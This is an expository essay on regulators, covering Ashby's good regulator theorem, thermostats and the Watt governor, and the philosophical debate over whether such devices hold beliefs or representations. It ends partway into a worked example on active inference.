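# Thermostats, Ashby's homeostat and the good regulator theorem: where regulation ends and mind begins

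## What a regulator is, and three questions to ask about one

A regulator is a system that acts to keep some quantity within a desired range despite disturbances, outside influences that tend to push it out of that range. A thermostat regulates the temperature of a room, a governor regulates the speed of a steam engine, and a mammal's nervous system regulates the temperature of its blood. Philosophers took an interest because a thermostat responds to the state of the room in a way that serves an end, and minds seem to do the same. A definition of mind that fits people and cats often fits a thermostat too, in which case whoever proposed it must accept that a thermostat has a mind or change the definition.

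Much of the vocabulary comes from cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener defined as the science of control and communication in animals and machines. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, one of its main theorists, built the homeostat, a machine that changes itself until it is stable. In 1970 he and the engineer Roger Conant published a theorem that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates.

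### The parts of an act of regulation

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, describe regulation with a scheme that they took over from the theorist Gerd Sommerhoff. A cyclist on a windy day, an everyday case from Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), has all the parts:

- The disturbance, D, is the wind, which gusts now from one side and now from the other.
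- The regulated system, S, is the bicycle with the rider's body on it, which the gusts push about.
- The regulator, R, is whatever in the rider's brain determines which way the rider leans.
- The outcome, Z, is the angle at which the bicycle ends up. Some outcomes are good (small angles from the vertical), and these form a set G within Z.

Three mappings connect the parts. Each disturbance puts the system into a state (φ: D → S) and evokes a response from the regulator (ρ: D → R). The response and the state together determine the outcome (ψ: R × S → Z). The regulator is good if ψ(ρ(d), φ(d)) lies in G for every disturbance d that can occur. With only two gusts and two leans, a small table can show every case.

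| | Rider leans left | Rider leans right |
|---|---|---|
| Gust from the left | stays upright | falls |
| Gust from the right | falls | stays upright |

A rider stays up by leaning towards the wind, so one who can only lean left will survive only gusts from the left. Ashby generalised this observation into the law of requisite variety. Suppose that, for any fixed response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Then a regulator with c responses, facing r disturbances, cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below r/c. With eight kinds of gust and two ways of leaning, at least four outcomes remain.

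The scheme does not fix where the regulator stops and the system begins. In Conant and Ashby's example of a hunter shooting at a pheasant, the regulator consists of the variables in the hunter's brain, and the gun is part of the system, along with the bird. Someone else could reasonably include the hunter's arms or the gun in the regulator. Whether the regulator contains a model can therefore depend on where an observer draws the boundary.

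### Entropy as a measure of success

One can score a regulator by whether its outcomes fall in the good set, or by the average size of its errors. Conant and Ashby preferred entropy, a measure, in bits, of how unpredictable an outcome is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits because its result is easier to predict, and a coin with two heads has none. If gusts hit the cyclist equally often from both sides, always leaning left gives outcomes with an entropy of 1 bit, while leaning towards the wind gives outcomes with an entropy of zero. Entropy also applies to outcomes that an observer can sort into kinds but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

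Ashby used an everyday example to explain why low entropy is a mark of good regulation. A person in an air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn should not be able to tell what the weather is like outside. If the room gets warmer on hot days, information about the weather is getting in, and the air-conditioner is failing to that extent.

Low entropy doesn't guarantee a good outcome, though. A rider who leans away from the wind every time will fall every time, and that outcome also has zero entropy. In 1956 Ashby required a perfect thermostat to hold the temperature constant and to hold it at the desired level. The 1970 paper defines successful regulation as minimal entropy, so it keeps only the first requirement.

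### Feedback and feedforward

A regulator can get information about a disturbance in two ways. In error-controlled regulation, or feedback, it responds to a deviation after it has occurred, as when the cyclist feels the bicycle tilt and leans the other way. In cause-controlled regulation, or feedforward, it senses the cause of a deviation and acts before the deviation occurs, as when the cyclist sees the trees ahead bend and leans before the wind can tilt the bicycle.

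Conant and Ashby illustrate the difference with a cow. When the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. This is feedback, so the blood has to cool first. But Conant and Ashby say that if ice-cold air blows past the cow, a sensitive thermometer in its brain will show the temperature rising without falling first. The skin senses the cold, and the nervous system increases heat production before the blood cools. The feedback centre serves as a reserve. Conant and Ashby cite no experiment for this, so the cow is better taken as an illustration than as evidence.

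Conant and Ashby called feedback a "primitive and demonstrably inferior" method because it can never reduce the entropy of the outcomes to zero. Under pure feedback, the regulator detects a disturbance only through the deviation it causes, so some deviation must happen before the regulator can correct it. Feedforward has no such limit in principle, but in practice it counters only causes that the regulator can sense. A cow whose blood cools for a reason that its skin does not register still needs feedback as a reserve.

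### From governors to purposes

Feedback devices are much older than the mathematical theory of them. In the third century BCE, Ktesibios of Alexandria built a water clock with a float that opened a valve whenever the water dropped too low. In 1868 the physicist Maxwell, in *On Governors*, defined a governor as the part of a machine that keeps its speed nearly uniform while the driving power or the resistance varies, and he asked what happens to a small disturbance in such a machine. The disturbance can grow or die away, either steadily or in swings, and only one that dies away is acceptable. Maxwell also described how overly strong correction made one machine unstable. Adjustments to a governor by the engineer Fleeming Jenkin made the regulation more and more rapid, until the governor broke into a "dancing motion" and the main shaft began to jerk.

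The idea of regulation developed separately in physiology. In 1926 the American physiologist Walter Cannon introduced the word homeostasis for the stability that an organism maintains through its own reactions. He built it from the Greek for "similar" rather than "same" because the body keeps its conditions within a range. *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* (Bechtel and Bich, 2024) reviews his work. He put the normal daily range of human body temperature at 36.3 to 37.3 °C and the common range of blood glucose at 70 to 130 milligrams per decilitre. He also described many processes, acting together or in succession, that restore a quantity when it leaves its range. Later textbooks reduced all this to feedback towards a set point, the target value for the regulated quantity.

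Bechtel and Bich trace the narrowing to the cyberneticians and collect cases that fit the narrow picture badly. In a fever, the body defends a higher temperature than usual. Daily rhythms prepare the body for changes before they happen, which the biologist Moore-Ede called predictive homeostasis. The physiologist Romanovsky denies that the brain compares its temperature with a stored set point. On his account, several separate loops, each with its own effect on body heat, balance out at about 37 °C. If he is right, a regulator can behave as if it had a set point even though no part of it stores one.

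The step from regulation to purpose came during the Second World War. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had been trying to build a device for anti-aircraft guns that would predict where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their best-known paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), to that work. The paper counts behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its hands move towards no final condition. The paper then proposes keeping the discredited word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under negative feedback, where the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object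 does next. Purpose in this sense needs no future cause, because the error that steers the torpedo is a present relation between the torpedo and the ship.

Rosenblueth and colleagues also applied Maxwell's idea of instability to medicine. When a patient with damage to the cerebellum lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. They thought this looked so much like a machine with badly damped feedback that they suggested the cerebellum's main function is to control such feedback.

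### Three questions

People who ask whether a thermostat has a mind may be asking any of these:

- Does the regulator contain a model of what it regulates?
- Does it have beliefs or goals?
- Does it have experience?

An internal model is a part or state of a regulator that corresponds in structure to what it regulates, but this correspondence can be close or loose. Conant and Ashby start with a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, move to a relief model of Switzerland with exaggerated mountains, and end with a subway map on which only the connections are right. They find no natural boundary between models and other things. The cyclist's rule pairs each gust with a lean, so it corresponds to the wind in a weak sense. A cyclist who can work out what the wind will do beyond the next building has a model in a much stronger sense. Answering yes to the question about models therefore means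 little without saying which kind of correspondence is meant.

A belief is a state that is about how things are and can be mistaken, and a goal is a condition that behaviour is directed towards. The torpedo has a goal by the 1943 definition. According to Bechtel and Bich, the philosopher Hans Jonas objected in 1953 that this definition ignores the larger system that a feedback mechanism operates in and gets its goals from. On his view, warm blood is a goal of the cow, not of a centre in its brain. By the same reasoning, the torpedo's goal would belong to the navy that fired it.

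A system has experience, or phenomenal consciousness, if there is something it is like to be that system. Ashby's scheme of disturbance, system, regulator and outcome does not cover experience. He wanted a science of what machines do, whatever they are made of, and one can fill in every part of his scheme for a cyclist or an air-conditioner without learning whether either feels anything.

Answering yes to one of these questions leaves the others open. A subway map is a model of the subway, but nobody thinks it has beliefs or feelings. Knowing that a system has goals in the 1943 sense doesn't settle whether it has a model, because Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately left an object's inner structure out of their method. Two torpedoes may home in on ships equally well even if one merely turns towards the louder side and the other computes the ship's course. A person in dreamless sleep has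 no experience but still believes that Paris is in France and still intends to finish a degree. Conversely, a newborn baby may well feel pain while having little that anyone would call a belief. Anyone who argues from a model to beliefs, or from beliefs to experience, therefore needs a premise that connects them, and opponents usually reject that premise.

Some writers call regulators the lowest rung of a graded ladder of minds. On this view, a thermostat has a small amount of what a person has a lot of, and mind does not first appear at some higher step. Rosenblueth and colleagues graded behaviour in a similar way. An amoeba follows a source without anticipating where it will go. A cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be, which they called first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both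 the target and the stone, and using a bow and arrow takes a higher order still. They thought that people might differ from other mammals partly in the order of prediction that their nervous systems allow.

But they offered this as a classification of behaviour, and the answer to one of the three questions can be a matter of degree even if the answer to another is not. Models come in every degree of detail. It is much less clear that having experience is a matter of degree, because a creature with very faint experience still has some, and it is hard to say what would lie halfway between some and none.

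Ashby extended the idea of regulation to hunting for food and earning a living, and also to the tortoise's shell and the bark of a tree, which keep disturbances away from what lies inside. If keeping disturbances out were enough for the lowest rung of the ladder, bark would qualify. A defender of the ladder therefore has to name something that the thermostat has and bark lacks. The obvious candidate is that information about the temperature reaches the thermostat and changes what it does. Requiring a regulator to respond to information in this way would exclude bark but include Ktesibios' float valve.

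## The household thermostat and whether it has beliefs

An older household thermostat contains a bimetallic strip, made of two thin layers of different metals, such as brass and steel, bonded together. Brass expands more than steel when heated, so the strip curls towards the steel side as it warms and curls back as it cools. Manufacturers often wind the strip into a coil, attach one end to the dial and put an electrical contact on the other. When the room cools far enough, the free end meets a second contact, which closes the circuit and starts the heater. When the room warms, the end pulls away and the heater stops. Turning the dial rotates the coil, which changes the set point.

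If the heater started and stopped at exactly the same temperature, a slight draught would make it switch on and off repeatedly. A small magnet beside the contacts can prevent this. It snaps them shut when the strip comes close, and the strip must then warm some way before it can pull free. The thermostat therefore switches on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. Between the two, the contacts stay as they are, so whether the heater is on depends on which of the two temperatures the room reached last, and the position of the contacts is the device's only record of the past.

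### One heated house

Take a house with a 3 kW heater and a thermostat that switches it on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C. Let T be the temperature indoors, T_out the temperature outdoors, and u the heating in kilowatts, at most 3. The indoor temperature changes at a rate of

dT/dt = −0.2(T − T_out) + 2u degrees an hour.

The first term is the leak, which cools the house by 0.2 degrees an hour for every degree of difference between indoors and outdoors. The second term is the heating, which adds 2 degrees an hour for each kilowatt. This thermostat can only set u to 0 or 3, so the heater adds either nothing or 6 degrees an hour.

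When it is 5 °C outdoors and about 20 °C indoors, the house leaks 0.2 × 15 = 3 degrees an hour. It gains 3 degrees an hour with the heater on and loses 3 with it off. Each climb and each fall takes about 20 minutes, and the heater is on about half the time. At −5 °C the leak is 5 degrees an hour, so the house gains only 1 degree an hour with the heater on. The climb now takes an hour and the fall 12 minutes, and the heater is on about 83% of the time. In general, the heating over a whole cycle has to match the leak, so the fraction of time that the heater is on is

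f ≈ 0.2(20 − T_out)/6 = (20 − T_out)/30.

Below −10 °C even constant heating can't hold 20 degrees.

Anyone who logs the heater for a few hours can rearrange the formula as T_out = 20 − 30f and calculate the outdoor temperature without measuring it. But the thermostat stores nothing about the weather. It has no outdoor sensor or clock, and its only states are the curl of the strip and the position of the contacts. The fraction appears only in the observer's log, and the observer needs to know how fast the house leaks heat to interpret it. If someone opens a window and doubles the leak to 0.4, the heater will run constantly when it is 5 °C outside, but the formula will give −10 °C.

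Ashby's standard is that nobody should be able to tell the weather from the room. This room does fairly well, since its temperature stays within a degree. Still, a person with a good thermometer and a watch could tell that the day was cold because the room would warm slowly and cool fast.

A faulty thermostat is a useful test for theories of belief because what it does differs from what it should do. The table lists three faults, all at an outdoor temperature of 5 °C.

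| Fault | What the strip does | What happens to the house |
|---|---|---|
| A lamp keeps the strip 4 degrees warmer than the room | Curls as it would in a room 4 degrees warmer | Swings between 15.5 and 16.5 °C |
| Someone cuts the wires to the heater | Curls as usual | Cools from 20 to about 10.5 °C in five hours |
| The strip rusts solid with the contacts closed | Stays still | Heats up towards 35 °C |

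### Three beliefs and a goal

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist McCarthy (1979) ascribed three possible beliefs to a thermostat much like this one: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also ascribed to it the goal that the room should be OK. He did not ascribe to it any opinion about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heat is on, or any beliefs about its own beliefs. He also did not claim that it understands the concept "too cold". The sentence used to state a belief is in the observer's language, and nothing in the machine has to resemble it. He admitted that he chose the example partly to provoke people who thought it was sloppy to talk about machines this way.

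Behind the example is a predicate B(s, p), which means that the machine believes the sentence p when it is in state s. (It is an early relative of the belief maps in later theorems about regulators.) McCarthy thought it impossible to define belief directly for every machine in every setting. Instead, he listed tests for judging a proposed B:

- The beliefs should be fairly consistent and include the obvious consequences of some of them.
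- New beliefs should come from observation, from messages or from older beliefs.
- The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals.
- If two assignments account for the machine equally well, the one with fewer beliefs is better.

Under the preference for fewer beliefs, stones have none, because a belief would not help explain anything a stone does. The thermostat qualifies as having beliefs, although it does no reasoning. Its beliefs come from the bimetallic strip and lead to switching that serves its goal.

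McCarthy distinguished between legitimate and useful ascriptions of belief. An ascription is legitimate if it expresses the same information about a machine that it would express about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He said that an engineer can understand a single thermostat perfectly well without mentioning beliefs. He had a better case for thermostats as a class, because "it believes the room is too cold" fits them all, whether they use a metal strip, an expanding liquid or an electronic sensor.

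He also described a fault in his own house, where it was too hot upstairs. Perhaps the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or perhaps the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken; a controller couldn't turn off the flow of hot water because a valve was stuck. Talking about beliefs let the household list possible faults to check without knowing the machinery in detail.

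On McCarthy's (1983) account, a thermostat warmed by a nearby lamp has a false belief. It turns off the heater when the room reaches 16.5 °C because it believes the room is too hot. McCarthy quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control left in a cold draught will "think" the entire room is cold. If someone cuts the thermostat's wires, he would still say that it knows the room is too cold, since that description may help whoever has to fix it. A thermostat whose strip has rusted in place stays in the same state whatever the weather, so ascribing changing beliefs to it would explain nothing. Because McCarthy prefers to ascribe fewer beliefs, he would say it has none.

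The philosopher John Searle replied in 1980 that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. He argued that a theory fails if it gives beliefs to a piece of metal on the wall, because it was supposed to explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers. Real beliefs, he said, can be hesitant, dogmatic or superstitious. To explain why people talk as if thermostats have beliefs, Searle compared the device to the German sentence "Es regnet" ("It is raining"), which has no mental life and gets its meaning entirely from the people who use it. In his view, a thermostat's "beliefs" likewise come from its designers and owners.

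The faults make no difference to Searle. The lamp leaves the owner with a cold house, but in his view the thermostat isn't mistaken about anything. He would change his mind only if he had evidence that the thermostat had something like a brain's power to produce mental states. His example was discovering that it had miraculously acquired a nervous system. His complaint was about belief, which is a separate question from whether a thermostat might have experience, as David Chalmers has suggested.

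Searle openly asserted his starting fact without arguing for it. Most people would grant it, but it counts against McCarthy only if McCarthy used "belief" in its ordinary sense. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy replied that not all machinery has beliefs, and he excluded telephones, light switches and calculators. He ascribed beliefs only to systems about which someone's knowledge "can best be expressed" that way, and he held that thermostats are sometimes such systems. For example, one can usefully tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. McCarthy compared including thermostats to including 0 and 1 among the numbers. Nobody would need a number system just for sets with at most one member, but a number system should cover those sets.

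This answers the objection that beliefs would turn up everywhere, but not the objection that the thermostat's beliefs are borrowed, which did not much interest McCarthy. He preferred to consider mental qualities one at a time rather than ask whether machines have minds, yes or no (McCarthy, 1983). He thought a definition of mind that required most human qualities would exclude every existing machine, and people would lose the help that everyday psychology gives them in understanding machines.

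His answer to Searle creates a new difficulty because it makes belief depend on what "someone" knows. A child may need the idea of belief to understand the thermostat, while an engineer does not. This leaves unclear whether the thermostat has beliefs for the child but not for the engineer.

### Which room is the belief about?

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Dennett (1981) proposed that a system has beliefs if one can reliably predict a great deal of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. This means working out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and then predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett called this the intentional stance. Adopting it is a choice, but how well it works is an objective fact. Dennett wanted this objectivity because he thought it would be intolerable for something to be a believer for one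 observer but not for a cleverer one.

Daniel Dennett imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. They would still miss a real pattern, because there are countless ways to order 500 shares of General Motors, and all of them have much the same effect on the market. A lectern, by contrast, isn't a believer. One can "predict" that it will stay put by crediting it with a wish to stay at the centre of the civilised world, but everyone already knew that.

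The thermostat only just qualifies as having beliefs. Dennett first credited it with half a dozen, then argued that they have little content. It has no concept of heat or of a boiler. With a different sensor and output, the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. The equation for the heated house also describes a leaky tank, if T is the depth of the water, T_out the water level outside and u the power of the pump. So at most, we can say the device believes that something, A, is too F or too G, and that it should do K if it wants A to be more F.

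Dennett then improved the thermostat step by step. He gave it an eye that can recognise huddled, shivering people, and an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are. Given some facts about geography, it can conclude that it is probably in a cold place if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses the boiler fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition connects the thermostat's states to the room, and to one another, in more ways, so it could do fewer other jobs without a redesign. Eventually, nobody can in practice interpret its states as being about anything but heat and this particular room.

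Dennett found "no magic moment" in the transition from a simple thermostat to a system that really represents the world. He thought people differ from thermostats only in degree, though the difference is enormous. Even a person's beliefs could in principle fit another place equally well, since someone moved to a planet exactly like Earth would never notice.

The lamp is hard to judge on this account because Dennett thought that false beliefs need a background of true ones. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the bar stool is right about the bar and the stool. The simple thermostat has no such background. At 16.5 °C, its behaviour fits a false belief that the room is too hot and a true belief that the air around the strip is too hot equally well. The improved thermostat might detect people shivering while its strip read 20 degrees. If it then turned up the heating and stopped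 relying on the strip, one would have good reason to say that it had been wrong about the room and had corrected itself. With the wires cut, the stance wrongly predicts that the heater will come on, so one has to look at the wiring to predict what happens next.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett set a stricter test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many kinds of sensation. No single chemical explanation covers all of this behaviour, but we can explain it by saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. Beliefs then add something because they unify behaviour that no single mechanism explains. The simple thermostat fails this test because every time it closes the switch, the explanation is that the strip has cooled and changed its curl. McCarthy's point about the whole class of thermostats doesn't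 help, since beliefs there unify many devices and not the behaviour of any one of them. Dennett's improved thermostat would pass, since it might start the boiler because someone shivered, because someone complained or because it was December in Winnipeg.

### Whose mistake is it?

According to *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it. This raises the question of whether the thermostat beside the lamp is wrong about the room's temperature or its owner is merely unhappy with it.

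The philosopher Fred Dretske was more willing than Searle to attribute representation, but he required more than McCarthy did before calling it belief. Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, defined a representational system as one whose function is to indicate, by its own states, the condition of something else. Tachometers and doorbells qualify. He thought thermostats do too, since nobody could explain how a thermostat controls a furnace if nothing inside it represented the room as above or below the setting.

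Something that only indicates a condition cannot misrepresent it. Feser (2010), summarising Dretske's essay "Misrepresentation", explains that expanding metal is a natural sign of a rise in temperature, just as spots on the face are a natural sign of measles. Spots with another cause are a sign of something else, rather than a false sign of measles. In the same way, when a lamp warms a thermostat's metal strip, the strip's expansion is an accurate sign of the strip's own temperature, even if the room is cold.

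A device can be in error only if it has a function. When a short circuit makes a doorbell ring, something has gone wrong because the bell's job is to ring when someone presses the button. But people gave the bell that job, just as they gave the thermostat its job. Suppose the owner put the lamp there on purpose, to keep a spare room at 16 °C. The strip and the heater behave exactly as before, but now nothing is wrong. Whether the thermostat has made a mistake therefore depends entirely on what its owner wanted.

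Dretske therefore looked for functions that belong to a system itself, and he found them in learning. When an animal learns, it comes to use an internal indicator to control its movements because of what it indicates, and this history gives the indicator its function. To have beliefs, a thermostat would need a similar history. For example, a heating controller with ten sensors might try each in turn and end up relying on the strip because only the strip tracked the temperature of the room. No engineer would have given the strip that function directly, but an opponent could still say that whoever decided what counted as success for the controller had done so indirectly. Dennett saw less of a contrast here. He said that the intentional stance works on thermostats because engineers designed them well, and on people because evolution designed them to be rational.

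Others doubted that learning could do what Dretske wanted. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argued that his attempt to explain representation by combining correlation and function fails, and Slater argued in *Naturalizing Semantics* that his account does not establish that misrepresentation is possible. If a lamp could have warmed the strip during the learning period, then a curled strip never strictly indicated a warm room. It indicated a warm room or a nearby lamp, so it is still right when a lamp warms it later. If nothing except the room could ever warm the strip, it can never be wrong. Dretske needs the strip to indicate a warm room reliably while the controller is learning and then to fail afterwards, and he has to explain why the earlier period should fix what the strip means.

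In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau defined representations as states whose biological function is to guide behaviour in ways that suit certain conditions, which are what the states represent. If this definition applied to the thermostat, the lamp would cause a genuine error, because turning off the heater suits a warm room, whatever the temperature of the strip. But a thermostat has no biological functions. The centre in a cow's brain that regulates its blood temperature does have one, so it is a much better candidate for having representations.

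### A state that only reacts

A state can also represent something without its content making any difference. Dretske gave the example of a picture of a black horse pasted over a hole in a wall. A picture of a white cow would cover the hole just as well. He concluded that an internal representation counts as cognitive only if the properties that make it a representation at least potentially help to control behaviour. With the wires cut, the strip is like the picture. It still curls correctly and still has the function of indicating the temperature, but it controls nothing until someone mends the wires.

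In 2007 the philosopher William Ramsey objected that even a working detector does not function as a representation. A state that reliably reacts to some condition and sets off a response is a link in a chain of causes, he argued, and calling it a representation adds nothing to the explanation. For example, one can explain everything the float in Ktesibios' water clock does without saying that it represents the water level, and the same is true of the strip in the thermostat.

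On Dretske's view, the strip is in the circuit because of what it indicates, so what it represents helps to explain why the thermostat is wired as it is. That is true, but it explains a choice by the manufacturer, who also needed something that could move a contact. A glass thermometer indicates the temperature just as well, but it can't push a switch, so nobody builds a household thermostat around one. Once the strip is installed, its bending is enough to explain everything it does. If Ramsey is right, the lamp doesn't make the thermostat mistaken either, just as a cat's tail setting off a mousetrap doesn't make the trap mistaken about mice.

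Ramsey did accept that some states represent, such as those that stand in for things as a map does. To represent the house in this way, a thermostat would need a part that it used in place of the house. Imagine a controller that calculates when to start heating so that the house will be at 20 °C by seven in the morning. If it is 15 °C indoors and 5 °C outdoors, the equation gives 86 minutes at full power, so the controller starts at 5:34. If the window frames have since warped and the leak is really 0.3, the house will have reached only about 18.5 °C by seven. The strip and the wiring may work perfectly, and one can't explain why the house is cold at seven without mentioning that the controller's figure for the leak is wrong about the house.

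## The steam-engine governor and whether it represents anything

The governor that James Watt fitted to his steam engines keeps an engine close to its proper speed without storing figures or calculating anything, unlike a heating controller that calculates when to start. Since the early 1990s, philosophers have disagreed about whether any part of the governor represents the engine's speed.

Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, describes the problem that Watt faced. One engine might drive several looms, and connecting another loom would slow all of them unless more steam reached the engine. A worker at the valve might not react quickly enough. Watt's solution, which Leine (2004), in *The Watt Governor*, dates to 1787, adapted a device from windmills. It works in four steps:

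1. Gears turn an upright spindle at a speed proportional to that of the engine's flywheel.
2. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a heavy metal ball at its end. The faster the spindle turns, the further the balls swing outwards and upwards.
3. A linkage connects the arms to a throttle valve in the steam supply. Rising arms close the valve and sinking arms open it.
4. With less steam, the engine slows and the arms sink again. With more steam, it speeds up and they rise.

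Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, give the standard equation for the arms, which goes back to Maxwell and his successors:

d²ψ/dt² = (nω)² sin ψ cos ψ − (g/l) sin ψ − (b/m) dψ/dt.

Here ψ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, ω is the speed of the flywheel, and n is the gear ratio, so nω is the speed of the spindle. The left side is the acceleration of the arm angle. The first term on the right is the outward push from the rotation, which grows with the square of the speed. The second is the pull of gravity, which has less effect on longer arms (of length l). The third is friction, which opposes the arms' motion and has less effect on heavier balls (of mass m). Without friction, a disturbed arm could keep swinging indefinitely.

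A second equation describes the engine:

I dω/dt = k cos ψ − G.

I is the flywheel's moment of inertia, its resistance to changes in speed. The term k cos ψ is the drive from the steam, which shrinks as the arms rise, and G is the load. The speed is steady when the drive equals the load.

Suppose the arms are 25 cm long and the load takes half the maximum drive. Then cos ψ is 0.5, so the arms settle at 60 degrees and the spindle turns about 85 times a minute. If another loom adds a tenth to the load, the arms sink to about 57 degrees and the spindle settles at about 81 turns a minute. If the valve had stayed where it was, the load would have exceeded the drive and, according to these equations, the engine would have slowed to a stop.

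Weinberger argues that the governor is better understood as matching the supply of steam to the load. It does not hold the speed constant, although many textbooks describe it that way. If something else held the speed fixed, the arms would never move, and the steam supply could not follow the load.

### Van Gelder's two governors

Most cognitive scientists in the early 1990s took thinking to be a kind of computation on internal representations. The philosopher Timothy van Gelder offered the governor as a model for a different view in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). He first imagined how someone might regulate an engine by computation:

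1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they differ, measure the steam pressure, then calculate how much it should change and how far to move the valve.
4. Move the valve and start again.

Each step in the computational governor produces a representation, such as a number for the speed, that the next step uses. Wheeler (1993), reviewing an earlier version of the argument in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, noted that the parts of Watt's device do not send one another messages about speed or pressure. The device also has no separate stages of measuring, computing and acting, because the valve is already moving while the arms are still rising. In reply to the possible objection that van Gelder made the computational governor needlessly elaborate, Wheeler argued that a simpler one would still have to contain representations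 and computations to count as computational.

Van Gelder described the relation between governor and engine as coupling. The engine's speed appears in the equation for the arms, and the arm angle appears in the equation for the engine, so at every moment each affects how the other is changing. He suggested that cognition might work like this too, with brain, body and surroundings continuously changing one another, and that the mathematics of dynamical systems would describe the process better than talk of representations. He did not claim that a governor thinks. He thought the concept of representation was too simple to capture what the governor does, not that the governor was too simple to have representations.

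The most tempting reply is that the arm angle represents the engine's speed. Van Gelder gave four arguments against it:

- Standard explanations of the governor never mention representations, so the idea explains nothing further.
- Even if the angle correlated with the speed, correlation alone would not make it a representation.
- The two do not properly correlate except at equilibrium, because the angle lags behind whenever the speed changes. Those are the periods when regulation matters most.
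- The angle and the speed continuously determine each other, which is a more complex relation than one thing standing for another.

### Bechtel's reply and the lag

Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), answered all four of van Gelder's arguments. He started from a definition that van Gelder accepted, that a representation stands in for something else and so lets a system behave appropriately towards it. Bechtel's analysis has three parts, which in the governor are the thing represented (the flywheel's speed), the representation (the arm angle) and its user (the valve).

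The flywheel's speed cannot move the valve directly. On Bechtel's account, Watt added the spindle and arms to put information about the speed into a form that could work the valve. Anyone explaining the governor to a beginner would point this out first, so the explanation relies on representation even if it never uses the word. Bechtel agreed that correlation alone does not make the arms' angle a representation of the speed, but said that the valve's use of the angle supplies what is missing. He also saw no reason why a state cannot stand in for something it helps to change.

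The lag is a better test of Bechtel's view. Suppose several looms stop at once and the spindle speeds up to 90 turns a minute. For a moment the arms are still at 60 degrees, the angle for a steady 85 turns. Bechtel would say that the angle misrepresents the speed, as any representation may when it takes time to form. He cited the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who held that a state can represent something without ever correlating with it. On that view, a radiation alarm that had only ever given false alarms would still represent leaks. A thermometer also lags when carried outdoors, but people still take it to indicate the temperature.

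The idea of an error even helps to explain what happens next. The valve is set for an engine running at 85 turns a minute, so the engine keeps speeding up when it should be slowing down. If friction is too weak, such late corrections can build up into the kind of swings Maxwell analysed.

But the lag also makes it harder to say what the angle represents. While the engine is speeding up or slowing down, the same arm angle can occur at different engine speeds, so the angle alone doesn't determine the speed. The full motion of the arms does, because the first equation can be rearranged to give the exact speed from the angle, its rate of change and its acceleration, although the valve responds only to the angle. Bechtel's account depends on the user of the representation, here the valve, so he has to count the mismatch between angle and speed as error.

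Each steady angle also corresponds to a single load, because k cos ψ = G. If the governor's function is to match steam to load, as Weinberger argues, the angle could just as well represent the load. The valve would work the same way on either interpretation.

Van Gelder's argument from the lag therefore fails, because representations can lag behind what they represent. His argument about explanation is stronger, because the two equations already predict the lag and the swings without describing the governor as wrong about anything. Ramsey's objection to calling a detector a representation also applies to the arms. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) traces much of the unease about Bechtel's view to the way the parts act on one another by force. The spindle flings the balls outwards, and the arms push the valve. But if force were the obstacle, replacing the linkage with an electronic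 angle sensor and a small motor would remove it, and it would be odd if this turned the angle into a representation while the engine ran exactly as before.

The two sides disagreed less about cognition than about the governor. Van Gelder and his co-editor Robert Port allowed that states of a dynamical system can be representations, as long as the system's rules are stated in terms of numerical quantities and not of the representations as such. Bechtel conceded that the governor's representations are very low-level, and he welcomed the challenge of showing that a given behaviour needs higher-level ones.

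Long-range planning is the usual candidate for a task that requires representation, because the objects and events concerned are absent. The governor does not have to respond to anything absent, since the engine turns its spindle the whole time. This makes it a promising model for keeping a bicycle upright in the wind, but a poor one for deciding on Monday where to cycle on Saturday.

### Free energy and the predicting governor

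Active inference, a more recent theory, appears to put representations back into the governor. It holds that organisms perceive and act to reduce the mismatch between their sensations and a generative model, a probabilistic account of how hidden causes produce sensory signals. Variational free energy measures this mismatch. In its simplest form, when all the uncertainties follow bell curves, it is a sum of squared prediction errors, each weighted by its precision, a measure of reliability equal to 1 divided by the variance.

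Suppose that someone expects a room to be at 20 °C, with a variance of 4, and a thermometer with a variance of 1 reads 18. If μ is the person's estimate of the temperature, the free energy is, apart from a constant,

F = ½[1 × (18 − μ)² + 0.25 × (20 − μ)²].

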